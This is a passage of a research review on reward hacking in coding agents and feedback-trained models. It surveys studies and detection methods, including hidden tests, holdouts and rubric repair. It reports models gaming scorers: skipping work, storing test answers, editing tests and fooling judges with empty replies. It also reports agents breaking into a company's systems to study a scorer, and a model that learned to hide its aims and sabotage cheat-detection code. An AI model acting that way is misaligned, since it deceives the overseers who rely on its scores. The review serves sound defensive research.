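A model's skill does not determine how willing it is to take shortcuts. The newer, more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The formula also assumes that a model takes a shortcut only when it can't do the task honestly, but it might take one because it is less work.

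A stronger model can also produce more shortcuts on a task that can be solved honestly. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), agents wrote programs to place 26 circles in a square and maximize the sum of their radii. A second model read each program and flagged any that exploited the scorer. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex in one setting and 16.6 per cent in another, but none by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

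The reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it might have been lenient towards programs like its own. But the scores also suggest that the stronger model took more shortcuts. When no reviewer screened the programs, the stronger model's best recorded score was above 10 billion, which is impossible, since the best known solutions score about 2.636. The smaller model's best score was a plausible 2.636. The evidence covers one problem and two runs per setting.

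The agents could score well on this problem honestly, but once they reached about 2.636, little honest improvement was left. Raising the score further required an exploit, much as on an impossible task. Any loop that runs long enough may reach this stage, and a stronger model reaches it sooner.

Strong agents may also study the scorer. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation in July. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

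### Evolving programs that leave out the work

A flaw in the scorer is especially harmful in evolutionary search, because later programs inherit whatever exploit gave their parent its top score. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three search systems to ten problems in computer performance and found real improvements and several exploits.

One problem was load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many sub-networks called experts. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which processors should run them, so that no processor has much more work than the others. One evolved program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. The researchers then changed the scorer to require at least one copy of every expert.

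Another program had to send data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. It cut the cost by 90 per cent by leaving out some of the data. A third had to place models on processors without exceeding the processors' memory. The search deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. A language model keeps a cache of data about the text it has read, and for long texts the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The team used a language model to guide a search for a good rule for discarding part of the cache. One edit removed the short piece of code that kept only the highest-ranked items. The resulting program kept everything, so it lost no information and got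 an artificially high score.

These programs resemble the transaction scheduler that Oved and colleagues found, which handled only 3 of its 300 transactions. In each case the scorer measured how well or efficiently the program did the work but did not check that it had done all of it. A useful first test for any new scorer is therefore to submit one program that does nothing and another that ignores the main constraint, and see how they score.

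### Limiting edits and checking outputs

Cheng and colleagues recommend restricting what the model may change. In their experience, exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. For example, the model can't delete a memory limit that sits outside the marked section. They suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that the search has no reason to change. They also suggest limiting the number of changed lines, so that each new program stays close to its parent.

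They support these limits with examples, but other examples show where the limits fail. Poudel and colleagues had already confined the search to a small module with two functions, one that ranked items and one that selected them. The exploit arose in the selection step, which the search had to be able to change. It also required removing only a few characters, so a cap on changed lines would not have stopped it. Restricting edits can protect only the rules that are already written in the surrounding code.

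Poudel and colleagues instead made the scorer check each output before scoring it. For rules that select single items, a program must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats. Otherwise the program is invalid and gets no score, however well the model performs with the cache the program kept. For rules that keep or discard whole blocks of items, the check doesn't require an exact number. As the paper describes the conditions, a program that kept every block could still meet them, unless some fixed part of the code decides how many blocks to keep. An upper limit on the number of items kept would prevent this.

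A reviewer can look for exploits that nobody anticipated, but reviewing uses part of the search budget. With GPT-5.2-Codex, Ishibashi and colleagues' reviewer reduced the number of programs the search could try from 452 to 338 in one setting and from 742 to 568 in the other. Their figures don't support their conclusion that screening helped the stronger model. The best valid score without screening was 2.636 in both settings, and with screening it was 2.636 in one and 2.631 in the other. They identified the valid scores in the unscreened runs by discarding every score above 3. This worked because the exploits produced absurdly high scores, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.64.

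### Asking the model to review its own search

Self-critique is a cheaper remedy, since it needs no new tests or second model. Zhao and colleagues tested it in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that they include as an appendix. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) spent 100 steps improving programs on two kinds of task:

- **Kernel-Bench** has 43 tasks that involve speeding up small GPU programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation in a neural network. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation. The hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it.
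- **ALE-Bench** supplied 10 optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the hidden score covered all of them.

The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. By this measure, 73.8 per cent of Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8 per cent of ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the shares of runs that succeeded on the visible and hidden scores grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

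The reward-hacking rate for Kernel-Bench probably includes some legitimate speedups. If an operation takes up 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed makes the whole training run only about 0.5 per cent faster, and ordinary variation in timing could hide so small a gain. The result could then count as reward hacking even though the agent sped up the operation as the researchers asked.

The remedy, called retrospection, interrupts the search and shows the model its past code changes and scores. The model then assesses whether it has been exploiting the benchmark, and any warning goes into its later prompts. The researchers tried interrupting at random after 10, 15 or 20 per cent of steps, and also after every new best visible score. The table gives the share of runs that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

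| When the model reviewed its search | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The 73.8 and 46.8 per cent rates combine all these settings, so the first row better shows what happens without the remedy.

On Kernel-Bench, reviewing after 15 per cent of steps appears to help a great deal, while reviewing slightly less or slightly more often does nothing. There is no obvious reason for this, and with only three runs of each task per model and setting, chance is a likely explanation. Reviewing after each new best score has a clearer rationale, because a sudden improvement may come from an exploit. It produced the lowest exploit rate on Kernel-Bench but the highest on ALE-Bench, so self-critique of this kind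 is not a dependable remedy.

One reason may be that the review doesn't affect the scores. A program that the model itself has flagged as an exploit stays at the top of the ranking, and the search can keep building on it. The reviewer in the circle-packing experiment had more power because the search could not use a flagged program as a parent.

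## What models learn when they are trained on feedback

Training on feedback can also build shortcuts into the model itself. Some developers train models to revise their own answers, and others train them to score higher with a judge, a set of tests or users. In both cases, models have learned habits that raised their training score without doing what the developer wanted.

### Learning to revise from examples

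Models without special training often make their answers worse when asked to check their work. An obvious remedy is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. After each answer, the model received a message saying there might be an error and asking it to correct any it found. The message was the same after right and wrong answers, so the model had to decide whether to change anything.

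Kumar and colleagues built the training examples from the model's own answers. One method, STaR, keeps only the transcripts in which a wrong first answer became a right second one. Another, Pair-SFT, pairs one of the model's wrong answers with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table gives percentages of 500 test problems, and its last row shows SCoRe, the method they developed instead.

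| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. Every STaR training example showed a wrong answer being corrected, and the trained model still changed right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of these errors, but with Pair-SFT the second answer was then right exactly when the first was. No supervised method corrected many more wrong answers than the untrained model did. The highest rate was 5.4 per cent of problems, against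 4.6 per cent for the untrained model, a difference of four problems.

A second difficulty is that the examples contain the mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. Kumar and colleagues found that, as training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting first answers written by the original model but much worse at correcting its own.

### Why the second answer copies the first

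Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on the answers it currently writes. Kumar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, which rewards the model when its second answer is right. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model learned to repeat its first answer. This is behaviour collapse, in which a model taught to revise makes almost no real change between attempts.

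This shortcut arises because two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix its errors, or it can learn to get the answer right the first time and then copy it. Copying needs no new skill. The strategies give different results only on unfamiliar problems, where the first answer is more often wrong and copying it repeats the error.

Whether copying is a shortcut depends on the intended task. A better first answer is a real gain if the developer wants more right answers, but a model that copies it gets the reward for revision without learning to repair its work, which may be what the developer wanted. The accuracy of the second answer doesn't show whether the model revised its first answer or copied it, so the table also counts the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

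### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe makes copying less profitable in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer but holds the first answers close to those of the original model. With $r_2$ equal to 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the model maximises

$$r_2-\beta\, d_1,$$

where $d_1$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's first answers and the original model's, and $\beta$ is a large constant. The model cannot raise its score by improving the first answer and copying it, so it has to learn to write a different and better second answer.

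The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ is the reward for the first answer, the second answer earns

$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1).$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of $\alpha$ above 1. This table uses 2 as an illustration.

| First answer | Second answer | Second reward without bonus | Second reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
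| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus looks open to a shortcut of its own, because a model might gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Two right answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. Whether training encourages this depends on which answer gets credit for the bonus. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes SCoRe as computing the reward separately for each attempt, which would remove the incentive. The results also show little sign that the model learned to get first answers wrong. First-answer accuracy rose on MATH and fell by 1.3 percentage points, or two problems, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

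On HumanEval, Kumar and colleagues used an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Before training, 53.7 per cent of its first answers and 56.7 per cent of its second answers were right. After SCoRe, 52.4 per cent of first answers and 64.6 per cent of second answers were right. On MATH, revision after training corrected 29 of the 500 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. Both gains are too large to be chance. The paper's headline figure for MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, so most of the improvement comes from revision no longer doing harm.

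Removing the first stage cut the accuracy gain from first to revised answers on MATH from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Each drop amounts to about ten problems, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes. Training on single answers produced the most accurate first answers (61.8 per cent right), but revision lowered accuracy to 59.4 per cent.

SCoRe also passed a version of the test that multi-agent debate failed, in which a method is compared with the same number of independent attempts. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 per cent, while writing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 per cent. The revisions must therefore have added something that more independent attempts did not, although each revision also uses more tokens because the model has to read the earlier answer.

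### When the remedy fails in small models

When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the first answers grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. This training collapse differs from behaviour collapse, where training runs smoothly but the model settles on copying.

Cho and colleagues argue that the small model collapsed because it was already copying its first answer. When its second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two answers are almost the same, a penalty that discourages changes to the first also discourages changes to the second, while the reward pushes the second to change. To test this, they first trained a version of the small model to write a different second answer. That version did not collapse under the same kind of penalty, and the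 original did not collapse without the penalty. SCoRe's remedy for copying therefore seems to need a model that already changes its answers fairly often.

They propose another method, CoCoS, which drops the penalty and changes the reward. Each attempt's reward is the share of tests it passes, so partial progress counts. With their chosen setting, the total reward for a pair of attempts is

$$\tfrac12 r_1+(r_2-r_1)=r_2-\tfrac12 r_1.$$

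Cho and colleagues point out that rewarding only the difference between attempts would encourage a model to spoil its first answer, so they added the term $\tfrac12 r_1$. This weakens the incentive but does not remove it. Two right answers earn 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. A right first answer therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right second answer by more than one half. A model that mostly copies its first answer easily meets this condition, but a model that could fix most of its own errors would not, so the method might encourage wrong first answers as models get better at revising. Cho and colleagues report improvements over other methods of 35.8 per cent on one set of programming problems and 27.7 per cent on HumanEval, all with models of about a billion parameters.

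### The words of a correction without the correction

Training can increase the number of corrections a model attempts without making them better. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal signals while it writes. The pattern pushed the model off topic, for example towards cooking in an answer about tidying closets. Occasionally a model broke off with words like "wait, that's not right" and started again.

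To encourage a model to correct itself partway through an answer, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial answers that began off the subject, followed by an admission of the mistake and a proper answer. These made up between 10 and 90 per cent of the training examples. As their share increased, the model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

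This looks like surface self-correction, in which a model learns the form of a correction but not the skill. It would be a shortcut if a judge rewarded visible checking. However, the steering continued during the model's second attempt, which may have limited its quality. In a separate test on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, restarts succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with the steering off and about 50 per cent with it on. When Tsui trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on examples of corrections without steering, it got much better at correcting errors in its own replies. McKenzie and colleagues rightly treat their result as the outcome of one training recipe.

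Accuracy can also rise with hardly any self-correction. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in Korean, rewarding them for a right final answer and for following a set layout. They then showed the trained models 100 wrong solutions from each of two problem sets and counted how often the models found and corrected the mistake.

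| Model | Problems | Change in accuracy (points) | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | +1.1 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | +0.2 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | +1.4 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | +0.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | +2.7 | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | MATH | +3.4 | 29% |

Qwen3 8B gained 2.7 points on GSM8K while correcting only two of the hundred mistakes. This is unsurprising because the training did not reward revisions, but it is a reason not to treat higher accuracy as evidence that a model has learned to check its work.

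### Learning to say goodbye

Models can also be trained on reactions from real users, which may seem harder to game than a judge's marks because users decide for themselves what they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that people can attach to its replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to raise that predicted chance, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. At each of roughly 10,000 steps, the model learned from the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, which is a small best-of-n selection.

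They compared three versions with different weights on the heart prediction, and tested each with users on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to end conversations. When users typed gibberish or just "ok", the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

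Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but the middle version seems to show it too. It already shows more than half of the increase in "bye", and in one sample reply it wishes a wonderful day to a user who has just said hello.

The farewells explain very little of the gain in hearts, though. For every 100,000 replies, the highest weight added 28 hearts and about 2,080 replies containing "bye". If saying "bye" raises a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the extra farewells account for only about two of the 28. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed in the replies and confirmed with a separate classifier. That tone may be an improvement if the chatbot is meant to be pleasant company, but the helpfulness rating fell as the score rose, which matters if it is meant to give useful answers. The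 helpfulness rating is itself a proxy, because it comes from another reward model.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A reward model could then accept a farewell where the user expects one and reject it elsewhere.

### Answers with nothing in them

A judge can also reward a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model with a judge that compared each response with a known correct answer. The model began to write only an opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, and the judge marked it correct. In further tests, some judges sometimes accepted a response that was just a colon.

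This is a nearly pure shortcut, because the same few characters work for every question. Once a model learns such a response, training gives it no incentive to solve the questions. The team added empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training examples, and the judge then almost never accepted them. This fixed a known weakness, but a model might still learn to exploit another during training.

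### Satisfying the rubric

A judge might be harder to fool if it has to check specific points. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on open-ended questions about medicine and science. They trained one version with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

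Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This measure can exaggerate the growth in exploitation. A mistaken credit that comes and goes can count as new many times, while a criterion the model has learned to meet counts only once, so the share of rejected credits could rise just because real improvement had slowed. But other evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. The scores GPT-4o mini gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the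 model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it did not state the required point, and when it mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge therefore leaves fewer mistakes for a model to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

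Ordinary judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment with a known bias planted in the judge, which lets researchers see when the model starts to exploit it.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

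Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same panel to compare the medical model trained by the stronger judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. These are the changes in the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

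| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The answers also grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

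A doctor might reasonably prefer a complete answer to a brief one, so part of the panel's preference for the original answers is open to dispute. The fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link with the rubric's make-up is only a correlation. To test it, they would have to give accuracy more weight in the rubric and train again. They also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

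### Repairing the rubric before training

One response is to find gaps in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers that met every criterion in a rubric but contained a serious fault. For example, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks under a rubric that requires only the capital of France. Another model confirmed the fault, and a third revised the rubric. The revision was kept only if the faulty answer lost marks and a reviewer found that the other valid criteria remained. The process ran for at most seven rounds.

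In pairs of answers where one was known to be better, repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. The figure for repaired rubrics was only 71.7 per cent when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

When three small models were trained with the rubrics, the repaired versions gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the comparisons do not track the training score against an independent score during training. However, the repaired rubrics still led after adjustments for length and formatting, which models often inflate to raise their scores. GPT-4.1 did the final judging and GPT-4.1 mini applied the rubrics, so the two may share errors.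 The method also catches only the faults that the attacking model can find, and a model in training may find others over thousands of steps.

### Changing the rubric at every step

Another response is to keep the criteria unchanged but make each one an unreliable source of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stayed fair.

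Suppose an answer beats the average of its group by four points. If all four come from one criterion, removing half the criteria at random leaves a lead of either four or zero. If they come from four criteria worth one point each, the lead is usually one, two or three. The average lead is two in both cases, but the standard deviation is two in the first and one in the second. An answer that depends on a single trick therefore gets a noisier reward, so the model should learn the trick more slowly. This explanation is an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

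Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, marked their answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for this model, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

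| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more. The model trained on all criteria peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the best score late in training with dropout. A developer who can use a trusted judge for occasional checks should therefore use it to decide when to stop training. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

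The benefit was also less consistent in smaller models. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, removing half the criteria made no difference to the late medical score. Each setting had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Late in training, the model without dropout filled its answers with repeated headings and empty lists, and all its science answers reached the length limit. It may therefore have lost some marks because its answers were cut off. The models with dropout produced more varied text.

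Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and removing them as a block improved the stronger judge's scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad had the opposite effect, and the late medical score of 27.0 was below that of the model trained without any intervention.

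### Exploits after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may also make a model more willing to exploit whatever scores it. Thaman (2026) found an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for a sibling trained by reinforcement learning. The gap is large, and comparing siblings removes many other differences between models. But this is one pair, and the training may have changed skill as well as willingness. Testing several stages of the same training run, on tasks that each version can solve honestly, would help separate the two.

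Models can also learn to cheat from examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models learned to cheat when as little as 1 per cent of their training data contained cheating. Developers often train one model on transcripts written by another. If they filter those transcripts to keep only successful runs, they will also keep any cheating that passed the tests. To find it, they would have to check how each run succeeded.

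A more serious worry is that learning to cheat on tests leads to other misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that were vulnerable to them. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious requests, hide its aims and sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the effect depends partly on whether training presents cheating as a violation. Because the researchers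 supplied the cheating methods and chose vulnerable tasks, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

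## Detecting shortcuts with independent scores and unsolvable cases

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by examining only a loop's outputs and their scores. This method works even when the model's reasoning is hidden, and it is easy to repeat over thousands of outputs. There are three common designs. The first scores the finished work with a measure that the loop never tried to raise, such as human ratings or hidden tests. The second, a frozen holdout, keeps some inputs out of the loop from the start and later scores the system on them. The third adds a canary case, which no honest attempt can pass.

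An agent can cheat and still submit good work, so checking only the work can miss the cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) used one detector that judged the submitted work and another that flagged any change to the test files. The two sometimes disagreed because an agent had altered the test files but also produced a correct answer. A user who only needs a correct program can accept such a run, but it still matters to someone who wants to predict the agent's behaviour.

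### Scores that the loop never tried to raise

If revision really improves the work, scores that played no part in the revision should improve too. Pan and colleagues checked for this by having people mark essays that a model had revised for its own judge, and SpecBench does so by comparing results on visible and hidden tests.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked how well hidden tests detect shortcuts. They gave three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) 154 hard programming-contest problems. They hid 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a folder where the agents could read and edit them. A person reviewed the 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.

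| What the reviewer found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers to the visible tests | 7 |
| A heuristic that works for only some inputs | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

A heuristic might solve small inputs properly and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. This is a shortcut by the definition used here, so ten of the 14 flags were correct. The other four flagged solutions didn't use shortcuts, and each had failed only one hidden test. Ignoring single failures would have cleared them, but might also have cleared some solutions that did use shortcuts.

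The hidden tests in *EvilGenie* also missed some shortcuts. On the 145 problems with sound tests, six heuristic solutions passed all the visible tests, and three of them also passed all the hidden ones. These hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. The hidden tests were better at detecting crude cheating, since no solution with stored answers passed all of them on those problems. SpecBench's hidden tests, which combine features, are more demanding.

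An agent that cheats and still fails the visible tests produces no gap between its visible and independent scores. Claude Code, for example, sometimes stored answers for a few tests and failed others. Missing such cases matters little to someone deciding whether to use the program, but a study that examines only passing solutions will underestimate how often agents cheat.

Hidden tests are useful only while the agent doesn't know what they contain, because an agent that knows can raise both scores together. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

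### Whether a gap proves a shortcut

When we infer a shortcut from a gap between two measures, we make three assumptions, any of which can be wrong. We assume that good work would score equally well on both measures, that the second measure is right when they disagree, and that the extra points on the first came from something other than doing the task.

One objection is that the agent may lack the ability to do better. Zhao and colleagues reply that SpecBench's reference solutions pass both sets of tests, but this shows only that the task is possible, not that a particular agent could do it. Their better evidence is that the gap on the database task shrank to about a quarter of its size when they showed the agent more demanding tests. This suggests that the agent could do much of the missing work once the tests required it. The gap grew on the compiler task, so inability remains a plausible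 explanation there.

But an agent's ability doesn't show how it earned its points, since an agent that can't write a compiler still takes a shortcut if it stores the expected outputs. One can find out where the points came from by changing the visible tests without changing what they test. SpecBench's fake compiler recognised each test program by its hash, a short code calculated from the exact text, so renaming one variable would have made it fail. The database with a separate handler for each feature should still pass if someone renames the tables. Both programs had large gaps, but the database was unfinished work and only the compiler's points came from a shortcut.

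A gap can also appear because the second measure is stricter. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code contributions. They would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests. But maintainers care about more than whether the tests pass, and may reject good work for other reasons.

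METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the original report, allows for this by applying the same review to the human-written reference fixes. All of these passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so an agent with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. METR says it is not claiming that agents are incapable of passing the review.

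A gap or flag rate from any detector means little without a comparison with untouched work. Singhal and colleagues ran their detector on prompts that no optimiser had changed, and it flagged 12.8 per cent of them.

The second measure may also be wrong. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed", although people had validated its 500 tasks. In *EvilGenie*, nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid answers, so a correct program can fail them. Checking that the reference solution passes would not reveal that a test accepts only one valid answer, because the reference solution gives that answer. Running several correct solutions written independently would be better.

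Luck can produce a gap even when both measures are sound. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 prompts that would each pass 60 per cent of cases in the long run, and tests each one on 20 cases. The highest-scoring prompt will pass about 80 per cent on average, purely by luck. On new cases it will average 60 per cent, a gap of 20 points without any shortcut.

Scoring the winner again on new cases with the same judge removes this luck but not the judge's preferences. Wahi points out that new inputs and new judges provide different kinds of independence, each useful against different shortcuts.

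| How the prompt is scored again | If it memorised its examples | If it repeats phrases the judge likes |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same judge | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Same inputs, different judge | Score stays high | Score falls, unless both judges like the phrases |
| New inputs, different judge | Score falls | Score falls, unless both judges like the phrases |

When two scores share a judge, a set of labels or a pool of tests, the absence of a gap between them is weak evidence that there is no shortcut. Changing both the inputs and the judge detects the most shortcuts, but a fall in the score doesn't show which shortcut caused it. Scoring the work with only the inputs changed, with only the judge changed, and with both changed does show this.

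### Frozen holdouts

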